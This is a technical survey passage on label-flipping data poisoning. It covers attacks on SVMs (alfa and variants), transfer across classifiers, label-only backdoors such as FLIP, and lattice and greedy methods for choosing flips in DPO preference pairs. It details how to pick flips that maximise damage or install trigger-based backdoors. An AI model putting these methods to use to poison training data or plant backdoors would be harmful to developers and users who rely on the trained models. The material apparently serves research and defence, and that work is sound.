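An invented two-dimensional dataset is small enough to solve exactly. The positive examples are at (1, 1), (1, −1), (3, 3) and (3, −3), and the negative examples are at (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (−3, 3) and (−3, −3). With $C = 1$, a linear SVM learns the weights (1, 0) and an intercept of zero, so the boundary is the vertical axis. The four near points have a margin of 1 and the four far points have a margin of 3. The far points have $\alpha = 0$, so deleting all four would not move the boundary.

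The attacker can flip two labels. The table gives the retrained classifier for several choices, with its errors counted against the true labels.

| Flipped points | Learned weights | Rotation of the boundary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | – | 0 of 8 |
| Near, opposite corners: (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0.67, −0.33) | 27° | 0 of 8 |
| Far, opposite corners: (3, 3) and (−3, −3) | (0.33, −0.67) | 63° | 4 of 8 |
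| Far, both at the top: (3, 3) and (−3, 3) | (0.33, 0) | 0° | 0 of 8 |
| Far, both positive: (3, 3) and (3, −3) | (0, 0), intercept −1 | No boundary | 4 of 8 |

The most harmful rotation comes from flipping points that had no influence on the boundary before the attack. After the flip, (3, 3) has a negative label, a margin of −3 and a hinge loss of 4, which training can reduce by rotating the boundary. The correctly labeled point (1, 1) counteracts this rotation, but it has less effect because a change in the weights moves the score of (3, 3) three times as far. If the attacker flips the near point instead, the far point keeps its true label and limits the rotation.

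When features are the same size, flipping a point beyond the margin changes the hinge-loss gradient less than flipping one within it, as in the earlier preference example. A point far from the boundary can still do more harm because its features are larger in the direction that matters and its flipped label keeps producing a loss until the boundary has moved a long way. Flipping a misclassified point can help the defender, because its original label was pulling the boundary away from most of its neighbours.

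The flips also have to push the boundary in the same direction. A negative label at (3, 3) and a positive label at (−3, −3) both push it clockwise. If the positive label is at (−3, 3) instead, the two pushes cancel, so the weights get shorter but the boundary doesn't move. Flipping two positive points makes six of the eight labels negative, and the machine then classifies everything as negative. That attack works by changing the intercept and would have no counterpart in preference data.

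### Random candidates and the largest rotation

The 2011 attack in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* builds on these two observations about confident points and agreeing flips. According to the 2015 paper, the method generates many candidate sets of flips, trains an SVM on each and keeps the set with the highest test error. The sets are more likely to include points that the original classifier gets right with a large margin than points on or inside the margin.

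To make the flips push the trained boundary in the same direction, the method draws a random second boundary for each candidate set. It favours flipping positive points on the positive side of the random boundary and negative points on its negative side. The flipped labels contradict the random boundary, so together they push the trained boundary away from it. Different random boundaries give different directions to push in, and the search over candidates finds one that works.

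The 2015 paper revises this attack under the name alfa-tilt (alfa is short for "adversarial label flip attack"). The procedure gives each point the number

$$v_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{C} - \beta_1 s_i - \beta_2 q_i$$

and flips the $L$ points with the lowest values. Here $s_i$ is the margin under the original classifier and $q_i$ the margin under the random one, each divided by its largest value in the dataset. Both constants are 0.1, a setting that worked reasonably on several datasets.

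In the eight-point example, suppose the random boundary has weights (1, 1). The far points (3, 3) and (−3, −3) have $\alpha = 0$ and the largest possible margins under both classifiers, so $v = -0.2$. The other two far points get −0.1 and the near points get about 0.2. The procedure flips (3, 3) and (−3, −3), the pair that rotates the boundary by 63°. With random weights (1, −1), it would choose the mirror image of this pair, which does the same damage.

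The revision, alfa-tilt, compares candidate sets by the angle between the original weight vector and the retrained one, rather than by test error, and keeps the set that produces the largest angle. The published formula maximises the cosine of the angle, which would select the smallest rotation and is presumably a slip. Measuring the angle doesn't require any test data, but the angle is a good guide to the error only if the data are spread evenly around the boundary. It also ignores the intercept, so in the example, a search by angle would never find the attack that makes the machine classify everything as negative.

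### Alternating between the labels and the classifier

The 2012 attack, called alfa, avoids the two-level problem by changing the goal. It looks for labels that the original classifier fits terribly and the retrained classifier fits well. Since a low loss on the tampered labels is also what the defender's training tries to achieve, attacker and defender now minimise the same thing, and one minimisation replaces the conflict:

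$$\min_{z,\,f} \;\; \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \big[\,\ell(f(x_i), z_i) - \ell(f_y(x_i), z_i)\,\big].$$

Here $f_y$ is the classifier trained on the true labels, $\ell$ is the hinge loss, and the flip budget applies as before. To solve this problem, alfa lists every example twice, once with each label. The flipped copy gets a weight $q_i$ between 0 and 1, and the true copy gets $1-q_i$. The method then alternates between two steps. With the weights fixed, it trains an SVM on the weighted copies, which is a quadratic program. With the classifier fixed, it chooses the $q_i$ that minimize the objective subject to $\sum_i q_i \le L$, which is a linear program. Neither step can increase the objective, and the procedure usually converges in five to ten rounds. The attacker then flips the $L$ labels with the largest $q_i$.

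When every flip has the same cost, the linear program reduces to a ranking. For a point with margin $m$, let $g(m)$ be the loss under the flipped label minus the loss under the true label. It equals $2m$ when $m$ is between −1 and 1, and $m+1$ when $m$ is above 1. After alfa flips some labels and retrains, the linear program selects the points for which $g$ has fallen the most between the original classifier and the current one, and alfa flips those labels in place of the earlier set.

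In the first round, alfa has no retrained classifier to compare with, so it sets all the new losses to zero. It therefore ranks points only by their original margins and starts by flipping those farthest from the boundary on their correct side. Both papers use this first step alone as a baseline attack. On linear support vector machines, alfa often does little better than this baseline.

The alternation can also get stuck. In the eight-point example, all four far points tie in the first round. If alfa chooses (3, 3) and (−3, −3), retraining reduces those points' margins under their original labels the most, so the choice is stable. If it chooses the two points at the top, the boundary stays vertical and the four far points tie again, so the ranking doesn't favour the better pair.

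### Gradients and clusters

The 2015 paper adds two attacks that directly try to increase the attacker's objective, the loss on the true labels. In alfa-cr, where "cr" stands for "continuous relaxation", a training label can take any value in an interval instead of only −1 or +1. The attacker can then compute how a small change in each label affects the loss and adjust all the labels slightly to increase it.

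This computation has to include the effect of retraining. Changing the label $z_\ell$ affects the score of a point $x_i$ directly, because $z_\ell$ appears in the formula for the score, and indirectly, by changing the values $\alpha_j$ and the intercept. The attacker can find the indirect effects by solving the conditions that an SVM solution has to satisfy, which are linear equations as long as every example stays in its group (margin above 1, exactly 1, or below 1). Examples do change groups, so alfa-cr retrains after each step. At regular intervals, it converts the soft labels back to real ones by flipping those that have moved the most, one the first time, two the second, and so on up to $L$.

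For a point with a margin above 1, $\alpha_\ell$ is zero and stays zero after a small change in the label, so every term in the gradient for that label is zero. In the eight-point example, alfa-cr would therefore begin with the near points, although flipping the far ones does more harm. The gradient for a far label can become nonzero only when the boundary moves close enough for that point to influence the classifier.

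The correlated-clusters attack uses no gradients. It starts with single random flips and, for each one, retrains the SVM and counts the errors against the true labels. It then tries random additions to these small sets, keeps the one that raises the error most, and builds on it. Each new set leads to $L$ more trials, each requiring a full round of training. If a set grows beyond the budget, the search undoes the flip whose removal lowers the error least. It regularly discards the worst sets and, after a fixed number of rounds, returns the best one it has found.

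This search measures the error after retraining, so it detects flips that work only in combination. It is also by far the slowest of the four attacks. By comparison, the 2012 implementation of alfa took about three seconds for 300 examples.

### What the attacks achieved

The 2012 experiments drew 200 training examples and 800 test examples from each of ten public datasets, with both classes equally common. They compared alfa with random flips, with flips of the points nearest to the boundary, and with flips of the farthest points, and averaged the results over 60 repetitions. Besides the linear SVM, they tested one with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

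$$K(x, x') = e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2},$$

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

The paper also measured how large a share of the labels each attack had to flip before the SVM did no better than guessing. The results for four of the datasets, with 300 training examples, vary widely:

| Dataset | Linear: random | Linear: farthest | Linear: alfa | RBF: random | RBF: farthest | RBF: alfa |
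|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acoustic | 42.5% | 18.8% | 17.4% | 22.6% | 13.7% | 7.8% |
| a9a | 44.5% | 26.7% | 29.9% | 36.1% | 20.4% | 14.1% |
| letter | 41.5% | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.3% | 14.2% | 11.9% |
| dna | 43.5% | 42.6% | 43.2% | 46.7% | 32.6% | 19.2% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that alfa needs fewer flips than the other strategies with both kernels. Their figures support this only for the RBF kernel, where alfa needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets at all three training set sizes. With the linear kernel, flipping the farthest points took fewer flips than alfa in 12 of 30 comparisons and tied with it in two. On the dna dataset with a linear kernel, choosing which labels to flip hardly helped.

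Some of the RBF results make the attack look stronger than it is. On the covtype dataset with 100 training examples, alfa needed between one and two flips on average to reduce the SVM to chance accuracy. But random flipping needed only two or three, so the classifier must have been close to chance before the attack. The experiments fixed the error penalty $C$ at 1 instead of tuning it for each dataset.

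The 2015 experiments used tuned SVMs. The first tests were on two-dimensional artificial data, with classes separated by either a straight line or a parabola. The attacker could flip 20 of 200 training labels, and the test set had 800 other points. The random baseline favored the attacker by keeping the most damaging of ten random draws. The largest effect the paper highlights came from the correlated-clusters attack on an SVM with an RBF kernel, which raised the error on the parabola data from 2.5% to 21.75%. alfa-cr and alfa-tilt did better than alfa on the straight-line data, but not on the parabola data.

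On five real datasets with 500 training examples each, the four attacks raised the error close to 50% by flipping 20% of the labels. Random, nearest and farthest flips hardly reached 30%. Correlated clusters was the strongest attack overall and raised the error of the RBF-kernel SVM to almost 50% on the dna and seismic datasets. On two other datasets, alfa and alfa-tilt did about as well as correlated clusters in a fraction of the time.

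An attacker who controls a fifth of the labels is powerful, but random flips at the same rate are a fair comparison, and they do much less damage. According to the 2012 paper, the kernel correction proposed in 2011 helped against random flips but still left an SVM badly exposed to alfa.

### Farthest points and bounded kernels

In the 2015 experiments, flipping the labels of the points farthest from the boundary worked fairly well against linear machines but not against those with an RBF kernel. In a linear machine, a far point usually has large feature values, and its effect on the weights is proportional to them. With an RBF kernel, every point has the same length in the kernel's feature space, because $K(x,x)$ is always 1, and its influence fades with distance. A flipped label far from the boundary then mostly changes predictions in its own neighbourhood, where there may be few test points.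 To shift the boundary where it affects more test points, the attacker has to flip groups of points closer to it.

In the 2012 experiments against RBF machines, farthest-first flipping still needed fewer flipped labels than random flipping on every dataset. Alfa was the only attack that consistently did better.

The second finding was that bounded kernels gave no protection in these experiments. A kernel is bounded if $K(x,x)$ can't exceed some fixed value, as with the RBF kernel. Earlier theoretical work had recommended bounded kernels for SVMs because they limit how much a small change in the training data can alter the classifier. On the artificial data, however, the attacks sometimes harmed the RBF SVM more than the linear one.

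The 2015 paper explains this by what the attacker can do. An attacker who can edit features can place a training example so far away that it dominates a linear machine, which a bounded kernel such as the RBF prevents. An attacker who only flips labels has to use the examples as they are, so the bound doesn't restrict them. The RBF kernel also makes the boundary more flexible, and therefore easier to distort. The 2012 paper offers a related explanation, that examples lie more sparsely in the RBF kernel's very high-dimensional feature space, so each one matters more.

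On the real datasets, the machines differed in $C$ as well as in kernel. Tuning gave the RBF machine a larger $C$ every time, for instance 64 against 4 on ijcnn1 and 8 against 0.016 on acoustic. Since $C$ is the cap on $\alpha_i$, it directly limits the influence of a flipped label. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that a small $C$ makes an SVM more robust to flipped labels, though it may reduce accuracy on clean data. The real-data comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the kernel from the effect of $C$. The artificial data, with $C = 1$ for both kernels, are better evidence of the kernel's effect but much further from practice.

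### How far the results reach

The 2015 paper leaves attackers with incomplete knowledge to future work. Later research has extended the two-level attack to models that the attacker can't inspect, according to *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025). Counting every flip equally toward the attacker's limit favours the attacks, because they rely on flipping confidently classified points, where a wrong label is most obvious to anyone who checks. For example, labelling an email full of lottery offers "legitimate" is a strong flip, but a reviewer would easily notice it.

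The training sets contained 100 to 500 examples, and their size affected the results. On nine of the ten datasets in the 2012 paper, the share of labels that alfa had to flip against an RBF machine rose as the training set grew from 100 to 200 and then to 300 examples. On the acoustic dataset, it rose from 2.9% to 7.8%. The share was roughly stable for linear machines. Neither paper tested whether the RBF trend continues in larger training sets, so the smallest percentages are a poor guide to the share an attacker would have to flip in a system with a hundred thousand labels.

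The error rates could also understate the damage an attacker can do. None of the four methods is guaranteed to find the most damaging set of flips. A month-long search might have shown how close alfa comes to that set, but it never finished. A defence that withstands all four methods may still fail against flips they miss.

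## Do label flips also defeat other kinds of classifier?

The attacks on support vector machines all try to raise the error rate of one kind of classifier. Zhao, An and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, describe an attack that covers several kinds and lets the attacker choose the goal. The attacker first trains the classifier that they would like the defender to end up with. Its weights are $w^*$. They then look for at most $L$ flips that turn the defender's trained weights $w$ towards it, by maximising the cosine of the angle between the two:

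$$U = \frac{w \cdot w^*}{\|w\|\,\|w^*\|}.$$

For an indiscriminate attack, the attacker trains $w^*$ on the same dataset with every label reversed. For a targeted attack, they train it on the target examples, with the labels they want those examples to receive.

The attack searches by projected gradient ascent. As in alfa-cr, labels can take intermediate values, and a number $z_i$ between 0 and 1 measures how far each label has moved towards its opposite. In each round, the attack adjusts these numbers to raise $U$, brings their sum down to at most $L$ if it is higher, flips the labels with the largest values and retrains the classifier.

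To find the right direction, the method estimates how each label affects the trained weights. The SVM formula $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$ also holds for logistic regression and for the least-squares SVM, which replaces the hinge loss with $(1 - y f(x))^2$. The method treats the $\alpha_i$ as constants, so its estimate of the effect of label $i$ is $\alpha_i x_i$. This estimate is cruder than that of alfa-cr, which also calculates how the $\alpha_i$ change with the labels, but it works for any of these models.

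The models differ in how much confident points influence them. In an SVM, a point with a margin above 1 has $\alpha_i = 0$, so the search usually considers it only if the random starting values flip it. In logistic regression, $\alpha_i$ is $C\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. The least-squares SVM penalises margins above 1 as well as below, so confident points keep a large influence.

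Zhao and colleagues ran the search 50 times per attack and kept the best result. On the W8a dataset, flipping 30% of the labels reduced an SVM's accuracy from 90% to 30%, a larger drop than alfa or random flips caused. They measured accuracy on the training examples, where a classifier that exactly reproduced the tampered labels would have scored 70%. At least 40% of the examples were therefore misclassified even though their labels had not been flipped.

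### Flips computed for another model

An attacker may know the training data but not which algorithm the defender will use. Zhao and colleagues computed label flips against five substitute models and trained eight kinds of classifier on the flipped data. The table shows some of the accuracies on Spambase, an email dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Flips computed for | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | Polynomial SVM | RBF SVM | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
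|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 45% | 47% | 62% | 55% | 35% | 68% | 70% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 48% | 63% | 67% | 33% | 69% | 70% |
| Polynomial SVM | 74% | 73% | 76% | 74% | 61% | 70% | 70% |
| RBF SVM | 83% | 81% | 84% | 54% | 78% | 71% | 71% |

Flips computed for one linear model did nearly as much harm to another, and also worked against most nonlinear models. Flips computed for the RBF machine hardly worked on anything else. On the Skin dataset, they reduced an RBF machine to 38% accuracy but left a linear SVM at 94%. This is probably because flips aimed at a linear model contradict one boundary across the whole dataset, which misleads any model that follows the broad trend, while flips aimed at an RBF machine can cluster in small regions that a linear model averages out.

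Part of the gap comes from the search for flips. Flips computed for a linear SVM brought the polynomial machine down to 62%, while flips computed for the polynomial machine itself left it at 76%. The method evidently finds less damaging flips when the model is harder to optimise against.

The apparent resistance in the last two columns is probably an artefact, because the paper defines a test set for this attack that reuses the training examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier that copies the label of the closest training example will then find the example itself, reproduce every flipped label and score exactly 70%. A decision tree that fits its training data closely will score about the same. These scores don't measure how well either classifier would do on new emails.

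*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives better evidence about trees because it measured accuracy on clean test data. Flipping 20% of the labels in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by seven percentage points. It lowered the accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, by less than one.

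### Random labels and memorised labels

Deep networks can tolerate a very large number of random labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 digits with labels drawn at random from the ten classes for every correctly labelled MNIST digit. In every 101 labels, the right one then appeared 11 times on average, and each wrong one 10 times. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, still classified 91% of clean test digits correctly. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, classified 40% correctly.

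Rolnick and colleagues propose that networks tolerate random labels because the gradients from those labels roughly cancel out. Within a batch of training examples, these gradients point in different directions, while the gradients from correct labels add up. In their experiments, larger batches made the network more robust, as this explanation predicts.

The network needs more data to tolerate more random labels. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels per correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. The whole training set grew about 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000 examples. Over the same range, the lead of the right label over each wrong one fell from 1/11 to 1/51. By the inverse-square rule for random flips, that drop requires about 21 times as much data, so random labels seem to increase a deep network's data needs about as much as a simple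 vote count's.

Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels to a fixed set of correct ones. A flip also removes a correct label, and they found that losing correct labels does more damage than adding wrong ones. They also limited their conclusions to noise that no adversary had chosen.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for random noise in which a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the wrong classes. With $K$ classes and unlimited data, a network whose estimated probabilities converge to the true ones reaches the best possible accuracy as long as the noise rate is below $(K-1)/K$. This limit is 90% for ten classes but 50% for two, because with two classes every wrong label favors the same class. Preference pairs have only two labels, so they would tolerate less noise than results on ten-class image datasets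 suggest.

Priebe and colleagues also note that deep networks can fit their training data perfectly, including the wrong labels. These networks can still tolerate wrong labels when classifying new images, because a large network can fit an isolated wrong label using details peculiar to that image, while the features that thousands of images share continue to follow the majority of the labels. A new image has the shared features but rarely the peculiar details. Nearest-neighbour classifiers lack this protection because each memorised label also determines the prediction for any new example that falls closest to it.

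Random flips have nothing in common that a network could learn. An attacker can choose flips that do.

### Tying a prediction to a pattern

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Attackers usually install a backdoor by stamping the trigger on some training images and relabeling them. The FLIP attack, introduced in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), installs one by changing only the labels, so the trigger never appears in the training set.

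The attacker first trains a network with an ordinary backdoor, using images that contain the trigger, and records how its weights change. They then look for labels on the clean images that would change the weights in nearly the same way. These labels start out as mixtures of classes, and in the last step the attacker flips the labels of the images whose mixtures most strongly favor a wrong class.

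The main experiment trained a ResNet-32, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture, and the attacker wanted the network to classify trucks with this pattern as deer. The table compares FLIP with relabelling randomly selected trucks as deer.

| Labels flipped | FLIP: clean accuracy | FLIP: triggered trucks called deer | Random trucks: clean accuracy | Random trucks: triggered trucks called deer |
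|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 91.7% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7% | 99.4% | 91.0% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9% | 99.8% | 90.0% | 23.0% |
| 5,000 (10%) | – | – | 83.0% | 94.9% |

CIFAR-10 contains exactly 5,000 training trucks, so at 5,000 flips the random baseline has labeled every truck "deer". The network then classifies trucks as deer with or without the pattern, which is why the baseline seems to catch up at that point. Clean accuracy, which was 92.4% without any flips, falls by about as much as it would if the network misclassified one of the ten classes.

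Jha and colleagues tested whether FLIP picks images that already resemble the trigger. They flipped the labels of the images whose pixels best matched the wave pattern, and with 1,000 flips this attack succeeded 17.9% of the time, hardly more than random selection. The choice of trigger also mattered. Small patches in the four corners worked better than the wave, with 99.6% success from 500 flips, but a trigger that altered only three pixels reached 30% with 1,500. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the wave pattern succeeded 57% of the time.

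In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) independently repeated the wave-pattern attack and got a 99.7% success rate with 1,500 label flips. Their version of the patch attack reached only 32%, but it put a patch in one corner instead of four. They also attacked three other pairs of classes, with success rates between 94% and 99%.

In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the attack work with far fewer flipped labels by letting the attacker choose the trigger as well. They trained a generative network to find a variation already present within the classes, such as background colour, and flipped the labels of the images that showed it most clearly. On CIFAR-10, flipping 0.1% of the labels outside the target class, about 45 labels, gave a success rate of 98.5%.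 Flipping the same proportion on CIFAR-100 gave 46%. The attack also requires a more capable attacker at test time, who can alter the whole image and knows its true class.

Xu and colleagues tried five training methods designed for noisy labels, and none stopped their attack. They suggest that these methods rely on label errors being random, whereas the attack's flips all train the network to learn the same false rule. Because the flips share a pattern, their gradients add up instead of cancelling.

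Targeted flips can work without a trigger. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) flipped 48 truck labels to "car", 0.5% of its training set, and reports that the classifier then called 96% of trucks cars while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so the attack changed roughly a sixth of their labels. The unchanged accuracy is a little odd, because misclassifying nearly all of a class that size should lower accuracy by almost three points. The paper puts this within the variation between training runs. Either way, the overall error rate is a poor way to detect an attack on a rare class.

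### What changes when the network learns its features

With a regularised convex loss, a linear model or a kernel machine has one best classifier for a given set of labels. The earlier attacks rely on this in their formulas for the effect of retraining. A deep network has no single solution, and the one it reaches depends on its random starting weights and the order of the training examples. FLIP therefore imitates individual training steps, averaged over as many as 50 networks, instead of solving for the final weights.

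Flips chosen this way still transfer to other networks. Labels that Jha and colleagues computed with a ResNet-32 installed the backdoor 98% of the time in a ResNet-18, compared with 82% for labels computed with a ResNet-18. The ResNet-32 labels also succeeded 63% of the time in a VGG-19, a much larger network of a different design. Knowledge of the data mattered more than knowledge of the architecture, and an attacker who could see only 20% of the training images succeeded 22% of the time with 1,500 flips.

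Xu and colleagues disagree with Jha and colleagues about transfer, calling FLIP highly sensitive to the defender's choice of network. Their setup was different, because they flipped fewer labels and counted triggered images from every class. Under similar conditions, Jha and colleagues had a success rate of only 58%, even with matching networks. The difference in setup therefore explains some of the weaker results, but it doesn't settle how much the choice of network matters.

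The attack depends on features that training produces. When Jha and colleagues used 1,000 flips computed from a network with random weights, the attack succeeded 12% of the time, no better than relabelling random trucks. After the attacker's network had trained for a single pass through the data, the attack succeeded 85% of the time.

A label-flipping backdoor can work even when the defender's network doesn't learn its features from the poisoned labels. Jha and colleagues took a vision transformer, a large image network, that was pretrained on other data, froze all but its output layer, and trained that layer on poisoned labels computed for a ResNet-32. With 1,500 flips, the backdoor worked 40% of the time. Training only the output layer is ten-class logistic regression, a convex problem, so a label-only backdoor doesn't need a deep network's non-convex loss. The trigger has to shift the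 fixed features in some direction $\delta$, which changes a linear score with weights $w$ by $w \cdot \delta$. The attacker then needs flips that turn $w$ towards $\delta$. The 40% may understate the danger, because the flips weren't computed for the transformer.

Features learned from flipped labels make the flips harder to detect. Dey and Islam scored each training image by how many of its 20 nearest neighbours in a network's feature space had a different label. They then measured how often a flipped image scored higher than an unflipped one, where 50% is chance. For dogs relabelled as cats, the figure was 55% using features from the network trained on the flipped labels, and 97% using features from a pretrained network that had never seen any of the labels. The same design as the poisoned network gave 99.5% when trained on clean labels, so the design didn't cause the low figure. While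 fitting the flipped labels, the poisoned network had learned features that placed the relabelled dogs among the cats.

The same distinction applies to reward models. If developers train only the output layer, a flipped preference pair can still look out of place among similar pairs. If they train all the layers, the flipped pairs also help shape the features that a defender would use to look for them.

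## Does the theory of choosing flips carry over to preference pairs?

An attacker usually has to retrain a support vector machine to learn how a set of flips changes it. Preference learning with fixed features is more predictable, because each flip shifts the gradient by a constant vector and the shifts from several flips add up. Yang and colleagues use this fact in two methods for choosing flips. Kusaka and colleagues use a closely related fact to reduce the number of flips that existing attacks need.

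### Why the shift is constant

For a pair with label $y$ and feature difference $d$, the log-linear DPO loss and its gradient are

$$\ell(\theta) = \log\left(1 + e^{-yu}\right), \qquad \nabla \ell(\theta) = -\beta y\,\sigma(-yu)\,d, \qquad u = \beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot d.$$

Flipping the label replaces $y$ by $-y$, so the gradient becomes $\beta y\,\sigma(yu)\,d$. Subtracting the old gradient from the new one gives

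$$\beta y\,[\sigma(yu) + \sigma(-yu)]\,d = \beta y\, d.$$

The two sigmoids are the probabilities that the model gives to the recorded label and its opposite, so they add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. In the earlier example of a short, accurate answer and a longer, less accurate one, the model gave the true label a probability of 0.69. The gradient from the true label was therefore 0.31 times the size of the feature difference, and the gradient from the flipped label was 0.69 times its size, in the opposite direction.

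The losses show the same thing. The flipped loss minus the true loss is exactly $yu$, which is linear in the parameters, so a flip tilts the loss without changing its curvature. This is also why the correction for random flips was simple with the logistic loss.

This derivation needs a logistic loss and a linear score, but not preference data, so it also holds for a spam filter trained by logistic regression, with the email's features in place of $\beta d$. Other losses can be compared in the same way. In the table, $t$ is the margin under the true label $y$, and $x$ is the example's feature vector.

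| Loss | Flipped loss minus true loss | Shift in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $t$ | $yx$ |
| Squared, $(1-t)^2$ | $4t$ | $4yx$ |
| Hinge, $t$ between −1 and 1 | $2t$ | $2yx$ |
| Hinge, $t$ above 1 | $t+1$ | $yx$ |
| Hinge, $t$ below −1 | $t-1$ | $yx$ |

The squared loss also has a constant shift. The hinge loss doesn't, so an attacker using it has to know where each flipped example will lie after retraining. The constant shift therefore comes from the loss function, and classical attacks on logistic regression could have used it too.

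### Steering as a sum of fixed vectors

Suppose that the attacker wants training to end at particular parameters $\theta^*$. Write $v_i = \beta y_i d_i$ for the shift that flipping pair $i$ causes, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on the clean dataset. Yang and colleagues add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ to this loss, which gives it a single minimum. Training stops where the gradient is zero, so a set of flips $F$ leads to $\theta^*$ exactly when

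$$\sum_{i \in F} v_i = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^*).$$

The attacker can compute both the vectors and the required sum before flipping anything. The required sum, on the right-hand side, takes one gradient calculation on clean data at the target parameters. The attacker can therefore check any candidate set of flips without retraining the model.

If the sum misses by a distance ε, the trained parameters still lie within $\varepsilon/\kappa$ of the target, where κ is the smallest curvature of the loss. The penalty guarantees only that κ is at least λ, so the bound may be too large to be useful when λ is small.

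Finding the set is still hard. With a single feature, suppose that four pairs have shifts of 3, 5, 8 and 13. A required sum of 16 has two solutions, 3 + 13 and 3 + 5 + 8, and the attacker prefers the one with two flips. A required sum of 15 has none. This is the subset-sum problem, a standard NP-hard problem, and with many features the chosen vectors have to add up correctly in every one of them at once. Yang and colleagues accordingly describe the general problem as NP-hard. The constant shift removes the retraining but not the search. (The same vectors also yield lower bounds on the number of flips an attack needs, which are of more use to a defender.)

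### The lattice method

The set of all sums of the $v_i$ with whole-number coefficients is called a lattice, and there are good approximate methods for finding the lattice point closest to a given vector. Applied directly, these methods could return useless answers, because a coefficient of 3 would mean flipping the same label three times, and the closest point may use far more flips than necessary.

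Yang and colleagues deal with both problems by giving every pair an extra coordinate of its own, with the value $M$. The required sum has zeros in these coordinates. With coefficients $z$, the squared distance to the target becomes

$$\Big\|\sum_i z_i v_i + \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)\Big\|^2 + M^2 \sum_i z_i^2.$$

When every coefficient is 0 or 1, the last sum is the number of flips. The method first uses LLL reduction to replace the vectors with shorter, more nearly perpendicular ones that generate the same lattice. It then rounds the coefficients to whole numbers one at a time, accounting for earlier roundings at each step. Finally, it converts the result back into coefficients for the original pairs and sets any below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

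A large $M$ rules out coefficients such as 2 by adding too much to the total. But if $M$ is larger than the length of the required sum, flipping nothing has a lower total than any correct attack. The smallest correct set, with $K$ flips, has the lowest total only if $M$ is small enough that, for every $k$ below $K$, the squared distance by which the best set of $k$ flips misses the target exceeds $M^2(K-k)$.

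These two conditions can conflict, and they did in both of the paper's tests. On random vectors, the guarantee against coefficients of 2 or more holds only from $M = 1.69$ upward, while the guarantee of finding the fewest flips holds only up to $M = 0.68$. On real preference data, the two limits are 6.72 and 1.32. The method still worked well at small $M$, and the paper describes the larger figures, 1.69 and 6.72, as conservative.

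Both conditions also concern the exact minimum, which the method only approximates. For 50 pairs, the worst-case guarantee allows a result more than 200 million times farther from the target than the closest lattice point. The method usually does much better in practice, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the experiments.

### The greedy method

The second method, which Yang and colleagues adapted from signal processing, starts by setting the remainder equal to the required sum. In each round, it picks the unused vector whose direction best matches the remainder, flips the corresponding pair and subtracts the vector from the remainder. It stops when the remainder is close to zero or the flip budget runs out.

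An invented example shows how the method can fail. Three pairs have shifts of (3, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and the required sum is (3, 2). Flipping the first two pairs gives exactly that sum. But (2, 2) matches the direction of (3, 2) better than either of them, so the method flips that pair first, leaving a remainder of (1, 0). It then flips (3, 0), which overshoots and leaves (−2, 0).

The method goes wrong because (2, 2) overlaps with both correct vectors. The overlap of two vectors is the absolute cosine of the angle between them, and the largest overlap in a dataset is its coherence, μ. If the shortest vector has length $b$ and the longest has length $B$, the greedy method is certain to find a correct set of $K$ flips when

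$$\mu < \frac{b}{(2K-1)B}.$$

In the example, the guarantee for two flips requires μ to be below 0.22, but it is 0.71. The method also ignores sign when it compares directions, so when the guarantee doesn't apply, it can pick a vector that points away from the remainder. Flipping that pair makes the remainder larger.

### Finding planted flips in real preferences

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of comparisons between Reddit comments. A frozen language model, DistilBERT, turned each comment into 768 features. The lattice method had to find seven flips among 50 pairs, and the greedy method had to find ten among 401.

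In every trial, the experimenters picked the flips at random, added up their vectors and used the total as the required sum. A solution therefore always existed, and the trials tested whether a method could recover it. The lattice method found nearly all the flips when $M$ was below 1.32 and got rapidly worse above that.

The greedy method had a budget of 15 flips. On 401 randomly selected pairs, the coherence was 0.81, the guarantee covered only one flip, and the method made more and more wrong choices as it went on. On 401 pairs selected for low overlap, the coherence was 0.26 and the guarantee covered two flips. The method did better there and often reached a remainder near zero after about ten flips. The guarantee seems pessimistic, since the method also kept working well beyond three flips on random vectors for which the guarantee covered three.

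These tests are easier than the general problem because neither had more pairs than features. The same is true of the tests on random vectors. In such cases the vectors are usually linearly independent, and when they are, only one set of coefficients can produce a given sum. An ordinary linear-equation solver would then find the planted flips without any search. The problem becomes hard when pairs outnumber features, which the experiments don't cover.

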